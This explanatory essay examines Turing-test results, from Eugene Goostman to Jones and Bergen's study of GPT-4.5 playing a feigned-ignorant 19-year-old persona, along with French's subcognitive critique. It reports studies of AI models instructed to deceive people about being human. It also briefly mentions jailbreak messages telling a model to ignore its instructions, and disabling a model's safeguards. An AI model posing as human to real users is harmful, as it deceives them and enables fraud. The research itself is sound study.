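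Any 13-year-old can add two marbles to two marbles, however poor their English. The persona therefore doesn't strictly excuse the answer, but it makes the answer look like cheek or boredom rather than inability. The same pattern appears in computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*. When Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, the program guessed "between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?", and it gave the same guess for an ant. Ernie Davis of New York University told Popular Science that people are easy to deceive because they normally assume, safely, that whoever is talking to them is intelligent.

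### Why a persona works

The effect of an excuse is easiest to see in terms of odds. After each reply, an interrogator who reasons well would update like this:

odds that the witness is human = previous odds × P(reply | human) / P(reply | machine).

An evasive reply is evidence that the witness is a machine if machines evade more often than people do, and the strength of that evidence depends on which people the interrogator has in mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot dodges every question, an ordinary adult dodges one in 30, and a child writing in a second language dodges one in three. The chatbot is then 30 times as likely as the adult to dodge a given question, but only three times as likely as the child.

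Suppose the interrogator starts from even odds and the witness dodges five questions in a row. If the dodges are independent, the interrogator raises the likelihood ratio for one dodge to the fifth power. If dodging is a fixed trait, so that one adult in 30 and one child in three dodge every question and the rest dodge none, the dodges after the first add no information.

| Replies | Chance of human, if the alternative is an ordinary adult | Chance of human, if it is the child |
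|---|---|---|
| One dodge | 1 in 31 (3%) | 1 in 4 (25%) |
| Five independent dodges | about 1 in 24 million | 1 in 244 (0.4%) |
| Five dodges from one trait | 1 in 31 (3%) | 1 in 4 (25%) |

A persona helps the machine avoid detection because it links the replies. A shy or cheeky child who avoids one question is very likely to avoid the next, so once the interrogator has accepted that explanation, they expect further evasions. If the replies were independent, the persona would improve the machine's odds by a factor of 100,000, but after five dodges the interrogator would still be almost sure it was a machine.

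Real people are less extreme than the last row assumes. If a third of these children dodge 90% of questions and the others dodge 5%, they still dodge one question in three on average, but five dodges in a row leave a 16% chance that the witness is human. That is much closer to the 25% for a single trait than to the 0.4% for independent replies. It also fits Weizenbaum's remark about explanations piling up, since even a cheeky child answers something eventually, and a long enough run of dodges will make even that persona implausible.

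The calculation leaves out how suspicious the persona itself is. Few human witnesses at such an event are likely to be 13-year-olds writing in a second language, but a chatbot's author would choose such a character. If one human witness in 100 makes this claim and one chatbot in ten does (invented numbers again), the claim alone has a ratio of 1/10. Multiplying that by 1/3 for the first dodge gives 1/30, the same as for an ordinary adult. An interrogator who included both ratios would have reason to be suspicious as soon as the witness claimed to be from Ukraine.

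People evidently do only half the calculation. They ask what kind of person would reply like this, and there is always an answer. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* similarly argues that if someone we can see echoes or parries our questions, we may think them stupid, drunk, brain-damaged or insincere, but it does not occur to us that they might not be human. That habit is sensible when everyone we talk to is a person, but in the imitation game it ignores the probability that a machine would have given the same reply.

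### Knowing too much and saying nothing

Judges can also mistake a person for a machine. One of the two human witnesses in 1991, Cynthia Clay, chose Shakespeare as her topic, and three of the ten judges marked her as a computer. At least one did so because they thought no human would know so much about Shakespeare. Since only two of the witnesses were people, the rules meant that a judge who marked Clay as a machine also had to mark at least one machine as a person.

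The judge was right that few people know that much, but the relevant comparison is with the programs of 1991, which could do even less. Computers are good at quoting lines from memory, but they were bad at answering questions like the one a judge asked Clay about why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson". She answered "His brooding" and went back to Shakespeare. A program that worked by spotting keywords would almost certainly not have produced that answer, so it should have counted strongly in her favour, however unusual she was.

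Some witnesses have escaped identification by saying nothing. In *Taking the Fifth Amendment in Turing's Imitation Game*, Warwick and Shah (2016) describe cases from their own events. In 2014 a technical fault kept the chatbot Cleverbot silent for a whole five-minute game, while the judge typed remarks such as "silence is golden". The judge marked it "unsure". At Reading in 2008 a program called Brother Jerome, which had similar faults, got four "unsure" verdicts in 12 games. The organisers count "unsure" as a failure to identify the machine, so Brother Jerome went unidentified in a third of its games, above their 30% pass mark. Warwick and Shah conclude that a machine could pass by never answering. They call this a serious flaw in the test, because accepting such a pass would mean agreeing that rocks think.

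Silence seems to be nearly neutral evidence. A broken connection is about as likely with a person at the other end as with a machine, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. No judge in these cases marked a silent witness as human. The flaw is in the scoring, though, and has little to do with Turing's game, in which the interrogator has to say which witness is which. The judge who was unsure about Cleverbot had correctly marked the other witness as human, and so would have named Cleverbot as the machine if made to choose.

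### Whether these were Turing tests

In his paper on the 1991 Loebner contest, Shieber mainly argues that the contest should not have existed in that form. He thought a technology prize is useful when it has a clear purpose and sets a task just beyond what people can already do. His model was the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, which a British industrialist set up in 1959 and Paul MacCready's team won in 1977. In 1991 the full Turing test was far out of reach, so the Loebner committee made it easier, and the easier version rewarded tricks.

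He imagined a flying prize founded in Leonardo da Vinci's day and awarded every year. Someone wins it by wearing shoes with big springs. Because a year is too short to invent the wing, everyone else builds bigger springs, and after 25 years the organisers announce that flight has made little progress. Epstein had said much the same about conversation programs written since ELIZA. In December 1992 Weintraub won again with the same strategy, this time with the topic "men vs. women".

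Shieber also doubted that anyone could restrict conversation to a topic. The referees had tried to settle what a judge could fairly ask about Washington, DC. A question about its zoos seemed fine and one about marmosets in the city seemed odd, but it was unclear whether a judge could ask about marmosets in the Washington zoo. Shieber argued that without Turing's open-ended questioning, fooling the judges no longer shows intelligence, even if one accepts all of Turing's reasoning.

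Defenders of the test have a good reply to all the cases above, because ELIZA's users weren't trying to identify anything, PARRY's judges couldn't ask questions, and the judges of 1991 had to be polite and keep to the subject. Shieber made the same reply about Eugene in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014). He cited a colleague who had judged that contest and estimated that each witness got only four or five rounds of chat. He added that if Turing's forecast of a 30% win rate after five minutes were the test, ELIZA had arguably passed it decades early.

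The reply works less well for Eugene than for the others, because Eugene's judges could raise any subject, as Warwick stressed when he announced the result. Kurzweil objected that claiming to be a child with poor English is "effectively a restriction", and he seems to be right, because judges who believe the claim will ask easier questions and accept worse answers. A ban on topic restrictions does not prevent this, since Turing's rules let a witness claim to be anyone. More time and more expert judges would make such a claim harder to keep up, but a program with more to say could also keep it up for longer.

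## Language models told to act ordinary

A large language model can talk about almost anything, so it needs an excuse much less than Eugene Goostman did. Yet the language models that have passed a Turing test did so while playing a character with excuses of its own. The best evidence comes from Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), the published version of the study in which interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen ran the same models with and without the character, which shows how much of the win rate depends on it.

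### The games

Jones and Bergen had earlier used a simpler game, in which an interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is human. In one such study, first released in 2024, interrogators took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time when it had a persona, and GPT-4o later reached 77%. These figures are hard to interpret because an interrogator who takes everybody for human will pass any machine. Turing's three-party game removes this problem, since the interrogator must choose between two witnesses, knowing that one is a machine. It had also been harder for machines, with interrogators in earlier three-party tests identifying older language models more than 90% of the time.

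For the new study, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Participants played eight rounds, half as interrogator and half as the human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side in an interface that looked like a messaging app, and could ask anything in messages of up to 300 characters. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The software delayed the machines' messages in proportion to their length, so that instant replies would not reveal which witness was a machine.

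A typical conversation in the 1,023 games had eight messages, so a verdict was usually based on about four replies from each witness.

The machine witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot scripted to act as a therapist. ELIZA served as a check on the interrogators, because a 50% win rate could mean either that people cannot tell a machine from a person or that the interrogators were not paying attention. Attentive interrogators should at least be able to spot ELIZA.

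### A bored 19-year-old

The language models received one of two sets of instructions. The shorter set, which Jones and Bergen call the no-persona prompt, told the model that it would take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the interrogator it was human. It also gave background, including the rules, a description of the screen, recent news, and things the other participants would know, such as the pay or the current psychology courses.

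Jones and Bergen's 2025 preprint includes the full persona prompt, which tells the model to play an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture, uses some slang and is not trying very hard to convince anyone. The character lacks "expansive world knowledge", leaves out full stops and sends very short replies. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five different ones on seven language models.

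Some of this works like the excuses of earlier chatbots, with boredom explaining dull answers and a narrow education explaining missing ones. Short replies also help by reducing the amount of text in which the machine could slip up. If each sentence had a 3% chance of exposing the model, for example, four one-sentence replies would carry a risk of about 11%, and four five-sentence replies about 46%.

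The character is also much less suspicious than a 13-year-old from Ukraine. The average age in the undergraduate study was 21, so a terse 19-year-old was about as ordinary a witness as an interrogator could expect. The machines did better on Prolific, where the average age was 39, even though such a witness should have looked more unusual there.

### Win rates

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
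|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona beat the real human significantly more than half the time, both among undergraduates and on Prolific. LLaMa with the persona did so only on Prolific. Among undergraduates, its win rate was close enough to 50% that chance could explain the difference. Without the persona, both models won clearly less than half the time among undergraduates. They also won less than half the time on Prolific, but chance could explain that result.

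Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants, who had to use a full 15 minutes. The typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%, over 396 games in all. Interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate than those who exchanged fewer.

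It is hard to say how much the extra time helped. LLaMa is the only language model that appears in both versions, and its win rate on Prolific fell from 65% to 56%, a drop that chance could easily produce with about 150 games in each. The replication also didn't test a language model without a persona, so it shows that a model can keep up a persona for 15 minutes but not how much the persona contributed to its win rate.

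### The same model, with different instructions

Jones and Bergen tested the same GPT-4.5 model with and without the persona, with no further training in between, and gave it the background facts in both cases. The gap of 37 percentage points therefore cannot come from a difference in underlying ability.

Instructions can bring out abilities a model would otherwise not use. For instance, asking a model to work through a problem in steps can raise its score on mathematics questions. The persona prompt instead called for giving shorter answers and showing less knowledge, and the win rate doubled.

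A defender of the test can accept this and still count the pass. If failing proves nothing about intelligence, the model's failure without the persona was a false negative. But the defender then needs the games the model won to contain good evidence of intelligence, and in those games the model was instructed to show less intelligence than in the games it lost.

The two witnesses with the lowest win rates were GPT-4o, at 21%, and ELIZA, at 23%, although GPT-4o can write a working computer program or summarise a book and ELIZA can only rearrange the words it receives. GPT-4.5's win rate varied greatly with its instructions, and without the persona it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

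The model also matters. Given the same persona, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and LLaMa 56%, and with about 250 games each, the difference is very unlikely to be luck. GPT-4.5 may have understood people better, or it may only have been better at imitating how teenagers type. We can't tell which from the win rates.

### What interrogators asked

Interrogators were free to ask about anything, and mostly made small talk. Jones and Bergen sorted the games by the strategies interrogators used, and many games involved more than one. In 61% of games the interrogator asked about everyday things such as the witness's job or plans for the day, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked whether the witness was human. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only about 12%, using the same kind of question as the sum and the chess problem in Turing's sample dialogue.

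The rules allowed hard questions, but in most games nobody asked one, so the 19-year-old persona rarely needed the excuse of not knowing much. This matters for the defence that a machine has to think well to survive open questioning.

Interrogators gave similar reasons for their verdicts. They most often cited the witness's writing style (27%), such as a typing error or more natural wording, followed by how the conversation went (23%), such as whether it flowed or the witness kept avoiding questions. Many reported only a feeling.

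Style also affects the guesses of people who read a single text and cannot ask questions. *A moral Turing test* reports experiments in which participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one. Typing errors, length and the use of words like "I" influenced their guesses, which were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time.

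Most of the popular questions in the Turing test games worked poorly. Interrogators did worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences. People have written a lot about falling in love or feeling the wind on their face, and language models learn from that text, so questions about seemingly essential human experiences may be among the easiest for them to answer. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore them. Jones and Bergen point out that few interrogators tried these methods, and that those who did may just have been better interrogators.

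The undergraduates identified the machines more often than the Prolific participants did, and they also asked more questions about logic and mathematics. These harder questions don't seem to explain the difference, since the undergraduates did better with almost every strategy, including the weak ones. They may have benefited more from sharing a campus with the human witness, which let them ask about local details such as where to get lunch.

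### Ignorance as a clue

Interrogators who gave a witness's lack of knowledge as the reason for their verdict were among the most likely to be right. One wrote of the witness they had picked as human, "They didn't know something that any AI should know." Another picked a witness because making an error seemed human.

This supports the criticism by showing that interrogators treat ignorance and error as signs that a respondent is human. It also confirms that Turing was right to worry about "deadly accuracy", which people now expect of machines in every subject, not only arithmetic.

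Interrogators who took ignorance as a sign of a human were usually correct, which complicates the criticism. They did better than interrogators overall, who were right in about 53% of the 1,023 games. If machines could feign ignorance as easily and convincingly as critics suppose, trusting it would not have helped. The real people must therefore have shown ignorance more often, or more believably, than the machines did.

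The more often machines imitate ignorance, the less reliable it is as a clue that a witness is human. Suppose that the human witness visibly fails to know something in 30% of games, and that when only one witness does so, the interrogator judges that one to be human.

| Share of games in which the machine shows ignorance | How often the interrogator is right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 30% | 50% |
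| 60% | 22% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why claiming not to know something is a useful clue only while machines do it less often than people. If a machine did it more often than people do, an interrogator relying on the clue would be more likely to mistake the machine for a human.

Only two of the six machines in the study had the persona, so the others were not playing a character with limited knowledge. The accuracy figures for each reason combine all the games, so ignorance may have been a good clue mainly against the models without the persona and a poor one against the 19-year-old. Separate figures for each machine would settle this, and someone could calculate them from the transcripts Jones and Bergen have published.

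Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". ELIZA's failures to follow the conversation probably hurt it in most games, but some interrogators took them for sarcasm, much as its creator had seen users do in the 1960s. Judges who know modern chatbots expect a machine to be polite and fluent, so a program that is neither has a small advantage that it would not have had in 1966.

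### Whether the persona was a cheap trick

Jones and Bergen anticipate the objection that the result was due to the persona. One of their replies is that every program needs instructions. Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's rules by hand, and a language model with no prompt would fail for trivial reasons, such as saying that it is an AI. Another reply is that developers could train a model to behave like the 19-year-old without a prompt, and this would hardly change what the result means.

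The model and its instructions passed the test together, and it is reasonable to judge them as a unit. This is a good answer to anyone who says the model did not really pass because people told it how. It doesn't answer the criticism about human weakness, which concerns what the instructions contained. The no-persona prompt also gave the model instructions, explaining the game and what it had to achieve, but the model still lost about two games in three.

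Jones and Bergen concede that this is significant, because it suggests that even strong models could not easily work out for themselves what would seem human. The people who wrote the prompt had already done so. This partly resembles the dozen-line program that forgets to carry, whose programmer supplied the understanding of human error. But a programmer has to specify each mistake, whereas GPT-4.5 turned a short description into suitable replies to unforeseen questions, which takes considerable skill with language.

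Jones and Bergen also argue that tricks alone cannot win a three-party game. The judge compares the machine with a real person, so a machine that merely seems plausible will lose. To reach a 50% win rate, it has to seem more human than the real person in half of its games.

ELIZA's results partly support this. It relied entirely on tricks, and won about a quarter of its five-minute games and a sixth of its 15-minute games. Evidently a machine has to hold a sensible conversation before a persona can raise its win rate above 50%. But once both witnesses can do that, small differences in style may decide the verdict, and a real person can lose on style as easily as a machine can. Someone who types complete, polite sentences may look like a chatbot beside a bored teenager. The comparison shows that tricks alone are not enough, but it doesn't show that the rest of the performance, about four short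 replies in a typical five-minute game, was difficult.

Jones and Bergen's third answer is to reinterpret the test, suggesting that it measures humanlikeness, with intelligence as only one ingredient. In 1950, intelligence was what machines most obviously lacked, so it made sense for Turing to imagine interrogators asking about chess and arithmetic. Machines now do these things better than people, and interrogators look for the difference elsewhere.

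This explains the results well, and it supports most of the critics' case. If the test measures humanlikeness, passing it is evidence of intelligence only to the extent that seeming human requires intelligence, which is the point in dispute. The results may not even show humanlikeness, since a machine that behaved exactly like the people it played against would win half its games, and GPT-4.5 won 73%. An interrogator who knew this could identify the witness who seemed less human as the person and be right 73% of the time, so in a sense GPT-4.5 was quite easy to distinguish from people.

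Jones and Bergen recognize the problem, but reply that some real people would also win more than half their games, because people differ in how typically human they seem. They conclude that the test measures how closely a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human, or how much it differs from the interrogator's idea of an AI. That seems right, and it means the result can change when those ideas change, even if the machine stays the same.

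They still think the test is worth running, partly because a program that strangers reliably take for a person could be used for fraud, whether or not it is intelligent. They treat a pass as one kind of evidence of intelligence among others. According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, the test as Turing first conceived it can now count as passed, but this too is only one piece of evidence among many.

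### What the persona experiment leaves open

The human witnesses were told to convince the interrogator that they were human but were given no persona, while GPT-4.5 was given the best of five approaches that had been tested. Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that people would have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. If so, some of the advantage behind the 73% came from coaching that the human witnesses didn't get.

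The persona prompt also changes many things at once. Leaving out full stops is a matter of style and not trying very hard is an attitude, while lacking general knowledge is a weakness in the critics' sense and bears most directly on their argument. Since each model received either the whole persona or none of it, the results show that the persona works but not which parts of it do. Nearly all of the gain may have come from brevity and slang, and none from feigned ignorance.

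To learn which parts of the persona matter, researchers would have to test them separately. One group of interrogators could talk to a 19-year-old persona who types the same way but knows as much as GPT-4.5 does, and another to a well-spoken adult persona who knows very little. If the full persona won 70% of its games and a version without the ignorance won 60%, researchers would need roughly 350 games with each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Jones and Bergen ran 254 with their most successful witness.

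### When judges only read

The largest recent study of machine imitation, published in October 2026, mostly did not use an interrogator. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, including captioning a picture, naming the first word that a cue brings to mind, and holding a conversation. They showed these answers to 1,916 human judges in 72,191 trials. In a typical trial, the judge saw one answer or one finished conversation and said whether a person or a machine had produced it.

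Their 2025 version of the paper, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, sets out the scoring. They summarise each result as

detectability = ½ × [P(judge says human | human) + P(judge says machine | machine)].

A score of 1 means that judges are always right, and 0.5 means that they cannot tell people from machines. In the conversation task, judges recognised people 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time, which gives a score of 0.57. The score would also be 0.5 if judges called everything human, so Zhang and colleagues checked for this and found that judges gave the two answers about equally often.

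BlenderBot, an older chatbot, was one of the best imitators. When two copies of it talked to each other, judges took the speakers for people 67% of the time, compared with 64% for conversations between real people. It imitated people a little better than ChatGPT-3.5, a more capable system. Zhang and colleagues found the same mismatch in picture captions, where one program scored higher than another on the standard measures of caption quality but was easier to identify as a machine.

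They explain the mismatch with a photograph of a dog that is mostly hidden. If people and a machine all take the dog for a wolf, the machine is wrong but imitates people well. If everyone gets it right but the machine describes the scene in a way no person would, it is accurate but imitates people badly. This is the critics' premise in its simplest form, but it doesn't require any pretence, since the machine really does mistake the dog for a wolf.

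Judges did better when they could ask questions. Zhang and colleagues built a phone app in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo together for one to 20 exchanges, and the judges told them apart every time. The model sometimes said it was an AI when a question was personal or unsafe, and it used technical terms from chemistry and physics with suspicious ease. Differences in the length and timing of messages may also have helped the judges.

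Zhang and colleagues then asked the human witnesses to pretend to be machines. The judges still identified everyone correctly. Turing had expected arithmetic to give away a man pretending to be a machine, but these witnesses failed more generally to write like an AI.

In a follow-up with 28 participants and 188 trials, Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5-Turbo with LLaMA-3-70B and switched off its safeguards. The judges no longer got every judgment right. The change of model may explain some of this, but a model without safeguards is also less likely to refuse a question and explain that it is an AI. Removing them could therefore have made the model harder to identify without making it more intelligent. Judges improved as the conversations went on, up to the limit of eight exchanges. Jones and Bergen found no such improvement with more messages in their 15-minute games, possibly because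 their models were playing a character.

Computer programs were good judges of some of this material. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into two groups, on numerical summaries of the text. For picture captions, it recognised machines 83% of the time, compared with 46% for people. In the conversation task, it also detected machines better than human judges did, although it saw only single sentences. BlenderBot was the easiest system for the classifier to detect but the hardest for human judges. Its sentences contained signs of a machine that people overlooked while they followed the conversation.

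Human judges who received feedback on practice trials improved only slightly, and the improvement could be due to chance. A group of 33 AI experts recognised machine answers better than other people did, but were no better at recognising human ones. Jones and Bergen, by contrast, found no reliable link between interrogators' accuracy and how much they said they knew about language models. Self-reported knowledge may be a poor guide to expertise.

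Without preparation, chatbots are worse than trained classifiers at telling people from AI systems. In *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, Agarwal (2026) describes an experiment in which seven chatbots attempted this and identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. ChatGPT also did badly in Zhang and colleagues' conversation task when it had only the instructions. After seeing one labelled conversation, it recognised people 59% of the time and machines 56% of the time.

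## Human quirks and intelligence that is not humanlike

Interrogators can also recognise a person by traits that are neither weaknesses nor signs of intelligence. Most English speakers share a sense of which invented words sound cute, for example, but having it doesn't make them more intelligent. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) argued that traits like this would expose any machine that had not lived a human life, however well it could think. French accepted that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but objected that the test would fail some intelligent machines. The criticism about feigned weakness is instead that the test would pass machines that aren't intelligent.

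### The seagull test

French imagined a Nordic island whose inhabitants know of no flying animals except seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flying. They reject moving through the air because a thrown pebble does that, staying aloft because smoke does that, and having wings and feathers because penguins have them. They devise a test instead. They track a seagull and a supposed flying machine on two radar screens, and certify the machine only if they can never tell which is which. If it fails, they draw no conclusion.

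Pebbles and soap bubbles fail the seagull test, as they should, but so do helicopters, jets, bats and albatrosses. Perhaps only seagulls from that island would pass. Anything that passes can fly, so the philosophers' rule is sound, but an inventor whose working helicopter fails learns nothing from the result. French thought the Turing test had the same fault, since it detects only intelligence "as practiced by a human being". He also objected that it does not distinguish degrees of intelligence, although most people would rank a dog above a sparrow and a child above a dog.

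### Questions that need a human life

French called a question subcognitive if the typical human answer depends on unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. One of his examples uses reaction times. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". The day before the test, the interrogator measures how quickly a sample of people recognise the words in a list. Both witnesses then do the same task, and the interrogator decides that the one whose times are closer to the sample's average is the human. To match those times, a machine would have to know how strongly each concept brings every other one to mind. French thought it could hardly learn this except by living as people do. The links between breaking eggs, mixing flour and taking a cake out of the oven, for instance, depend on the order in which bakers do these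 things.

One of French's rating games asks witnesses to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible the invented word "Flugblogs" is as the name of a Kellogg's breakfast cereal. French, writing before blogs existed, thought it was awful, because "flug" brings to mind "thug" and "ugly" while "blogs" brings to mind "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" would suit a child's teddy bear, because it sounds like "snugly" and "cuddly", but not a glamorous film star. Interrogators can also use ordinary words, asking witnesses to rate dry leaves as hiding places, pens as weapons or grand pianos as wheelbarrows.

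French argued that nobody could draw a line to exclude such questions as unfair, because questions about jokes, poetry and analogies depend on the same associations. Answers can also reveal what kind of body a witness has, although Turing put the witnesses out of sight so that their bodies would not matter. Someone with eyes on their knees, for example, would experience and describe cycling, long trousers and crowded corridors quite differently.

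The argument has four premises:

1. Typical answers to subcognitive questions depend on living with a human body in a particular culture.
2. An interrogator can learn the typical answers in advance by polling people from that culture.
3. A machine that has not lived such a life will give less typical answers than a real person.
4. No rule can exclude these questions without also excluding the ones that test thinking.

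If all four are true, the test detects human experience, and an intelligent machine without that experience will fail.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts several of French's claims. Turing used typed messages to hide irrelevant clues, and organisers could hide reaction times as well. People's ratings may also vary more than French supposed. One of its contributors dislikes "Flugly" as a name for a bear because it resembles the slang word "fugly", and a grand piano's rating as a wheelbarrow may depend on whether it has wheels. Few interrogators would think of such questions. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiments did mostly make small talk, but this only shows that French's method is rare.

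Defenders could also say that these quirks are by-products of thinking, so the test is right to look for them. French partly agreed. He thought intelligence needs some network of loosely overlapping concepts, because people use it to make analogies and stretch categories. For example, shoes don't normally count as food, but they might to someone who hasn't eaten for ten days. But he saw no reason why an intelligent machine's network should be the same as ours.

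### Turing's answer about false fails

Turing conceded that a machine might think in a very different way from a person, but replied that this need not trouble us if some machine plays the game well anyway. This is a good answer to his question of whether there are imaginable computers that would do well in the game, because a single success settles it, however many other machines fail unfairly. But the answer depends on a success, and French expected none in the foreseeable future. It also doesn't help someone who has built a particular machine, watched it fail, and wants to know whether it can think.

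False fails also make a pass less convincing, and Turing's answer does not account for this. In the earlier illustration, where intelligent machines passed 60% of the time and unintelligent ones 1%, a pass raised confidence from 10% to about 87%. If most intelligent machines are too strange to pass and only 6% do, a pass raises confidence to only 40%. If feigned weakness also lets unintelligent machines pass 6% of the time, a pass leaves confidence at 10%.

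### Aeroplanes with beaks

*Turing Test Considered Harmful*, a 1995 conference talk by the AI researchers Hayes and Ford, objected to the test as a goal for their field. Hayes and Ford thought the test took an arrogantly narrow view of what is worth building. A dog would never win an imitation game, but dogs plainly have some intelligence, and a machine with a dog's abilities would be interesting to make. They argued that existing programs were often "valuable exactly by virtue of their lack of humanity", and that a truly humanlike one would be nearly useless. They called a program that could pass the test an "artificial con artist", because it would have to hide its inhuman talents and think constantly about the impression it was making.

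They also used flight as a comparison. Early inventors copied birds, which was sensible when nobody knew which features mattered. But progress came when engineers stopped imitating them and worked on separate problems such as lift and stability. Aeroplanes now fly far faster than any bird, though none can land on a branch. They wrote that disguising a computer's superhuman arithmetic to pass the test is like gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane.

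This argument is stronger as an objection to the test as an engineering goal than as an objection to it as evidence of intelligence. Someone could agree that imitation is a poor goal and still believe that any machine achieving it must be intelligent, just as anything that passes the seagull test can fly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that producing artificial people can be one long-term goal among others, and argues that there is little evidence that serious thinkers ever took the test to define the field. Hayes and Ford do give an example, a 1993 textbook by Matthew Ginsberg that defined AI as the attempt to build a system that can reliably pass the test.

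The history of AI since then only partly fits the comparison with flight. Hayes and Ford were right about what users would want, since companies sell chatbots for their usefulness, not their resemblance to people. But Hayes and Ford underestimated how capable a machine could become by copying people. The most capable general programs began by learning to predict what people write, which is a kind of imitation.

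Gonçalves responds to the charge that the test is tied to one species by pointing out that Turing moved from chess to conversation to meet Jefferson's and Polanyi's objections. He compares this to Karl Popper's rule that any idealisation in a thought experiment should be a concession to one's opponent. If an opponent says only conversation would convince them, offering it is reasonable even if other kinds of intelligence exist.

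This explains well why Turing chose conversation, and shows that he didn't think only humans could be intelligent, but it doesn't explain why the machine has to imitate a human. In Turing's 1948 chess game, a player already had to tell a person from someone following a program, before either critic had objected. Anyone who uses the test today to judge machines in general is still using a test designed to satisfy two particular sceptics.

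### Whether text can replace a life

French assumed that a machine could acquire human associations only by living among people. The computer scientist Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tried to get them from the web instead, using a search engine that covered about 350 million English pages. He took his questions from French's later paper *Peeking behind the screen* (2000). To rate "Flugly" as a teddy bear's name, he searched for pages that mentioned both "bear" and "teddy", and found that 421 of 508,833 had a word starting with "Flu" within ten words of "bear". Equivalent searches found 1 page out of 12,216 for a glamorous actress and 4 out of 21,682 for an accountant in a film. On a scale from 1 to 10, the bear scored 10, the accountant 2 and the actress 1, the same order French had given.

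Turney fixed his method in advance and allowed himself one try at each question, but the evidence is thin. The one page about an actress was actually about an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board. A wet bath towel and a hospital corridor both got the default score of 5 for smell because the search found nothing. Still, the experiment showed that people's writing reflects some of their associations. Turney agreed with French that the test is too centred on humans, and disputed only the claim that a computer without a body must fail it.

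The nearest modern equivalent of French's game is less favourable to machines. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with Italian speakers on invented Italian words. In one experiment, 60 people saw a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, such as "enfi" and "mavinchi", was closer to it in meaning. In another, 60 different people saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. Each experiment had 50 questions. The study also tested fastText, a much simpler program that represents a word by the groups of letters in it. The table shows how often each program made the same choice as an individual participant. The models' ranges cover two versions of the instructions, one of which told the model to answer as a young native speaker.

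| Program | Choosing between invented words | Choosing between real words |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 66% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 50–54% | 56–60% |
| o4-mini | 54–56% | 58–59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52–54% | 56–59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49–53% | 56–58% |
| Minerva-7B | 55–59% | 44–51% |

When both options were invented, most of the models did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Telling them to answer like a native speaker made no consistent difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that part of the cause may be that language models break text into chunks chosen for their frequency, which need not match the parts of a word that people notice. GPT-4o splits "glitter" into "gl" and "itter", which keeps the "gl" it shares with "glow", but it splits "glisten" into "g" and "listen".

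People also often disagreed with each other. Their splits on each question imply that two randomly chosen participants would have made the same choice only about 59% of the time. By that standard, the four general-purpose models did nearly as well as another person when the options were real words, and clearly worse when they were invented words. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of all five models tested and might do better.

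The same calculation causes a problem for French's method. His interrogator picks the witness whose answers are closest to the average, assuming this is almost certainly the human. But at least on the invented options, fastText's answers matched the participants' more often than the participants' answers would have matched each other's. On those questions, French's interrogator would probably have chosen a program that works from groups of letters over a real Italian. Most people differ from the average, so a machine that can predict the average will look more human than a person does. fastText did have some advantage here, since the experimenters had used it to choose the questions.

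Word associations show the same tendency towards the typical answer. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) compares the first words given in response to 490 cues by 100 people per cue and by 100 runs of each of three models. For "beach", the people gave 30 different answers, Mistral gave 17 and Llama gave four. Qwen, the largest model, answered "sand" every time, an answer given by 47% of the people. An interrogator who asked once would find nothing wrong with that, and only someone comparing many games would notice that the witness always gives the same answer.

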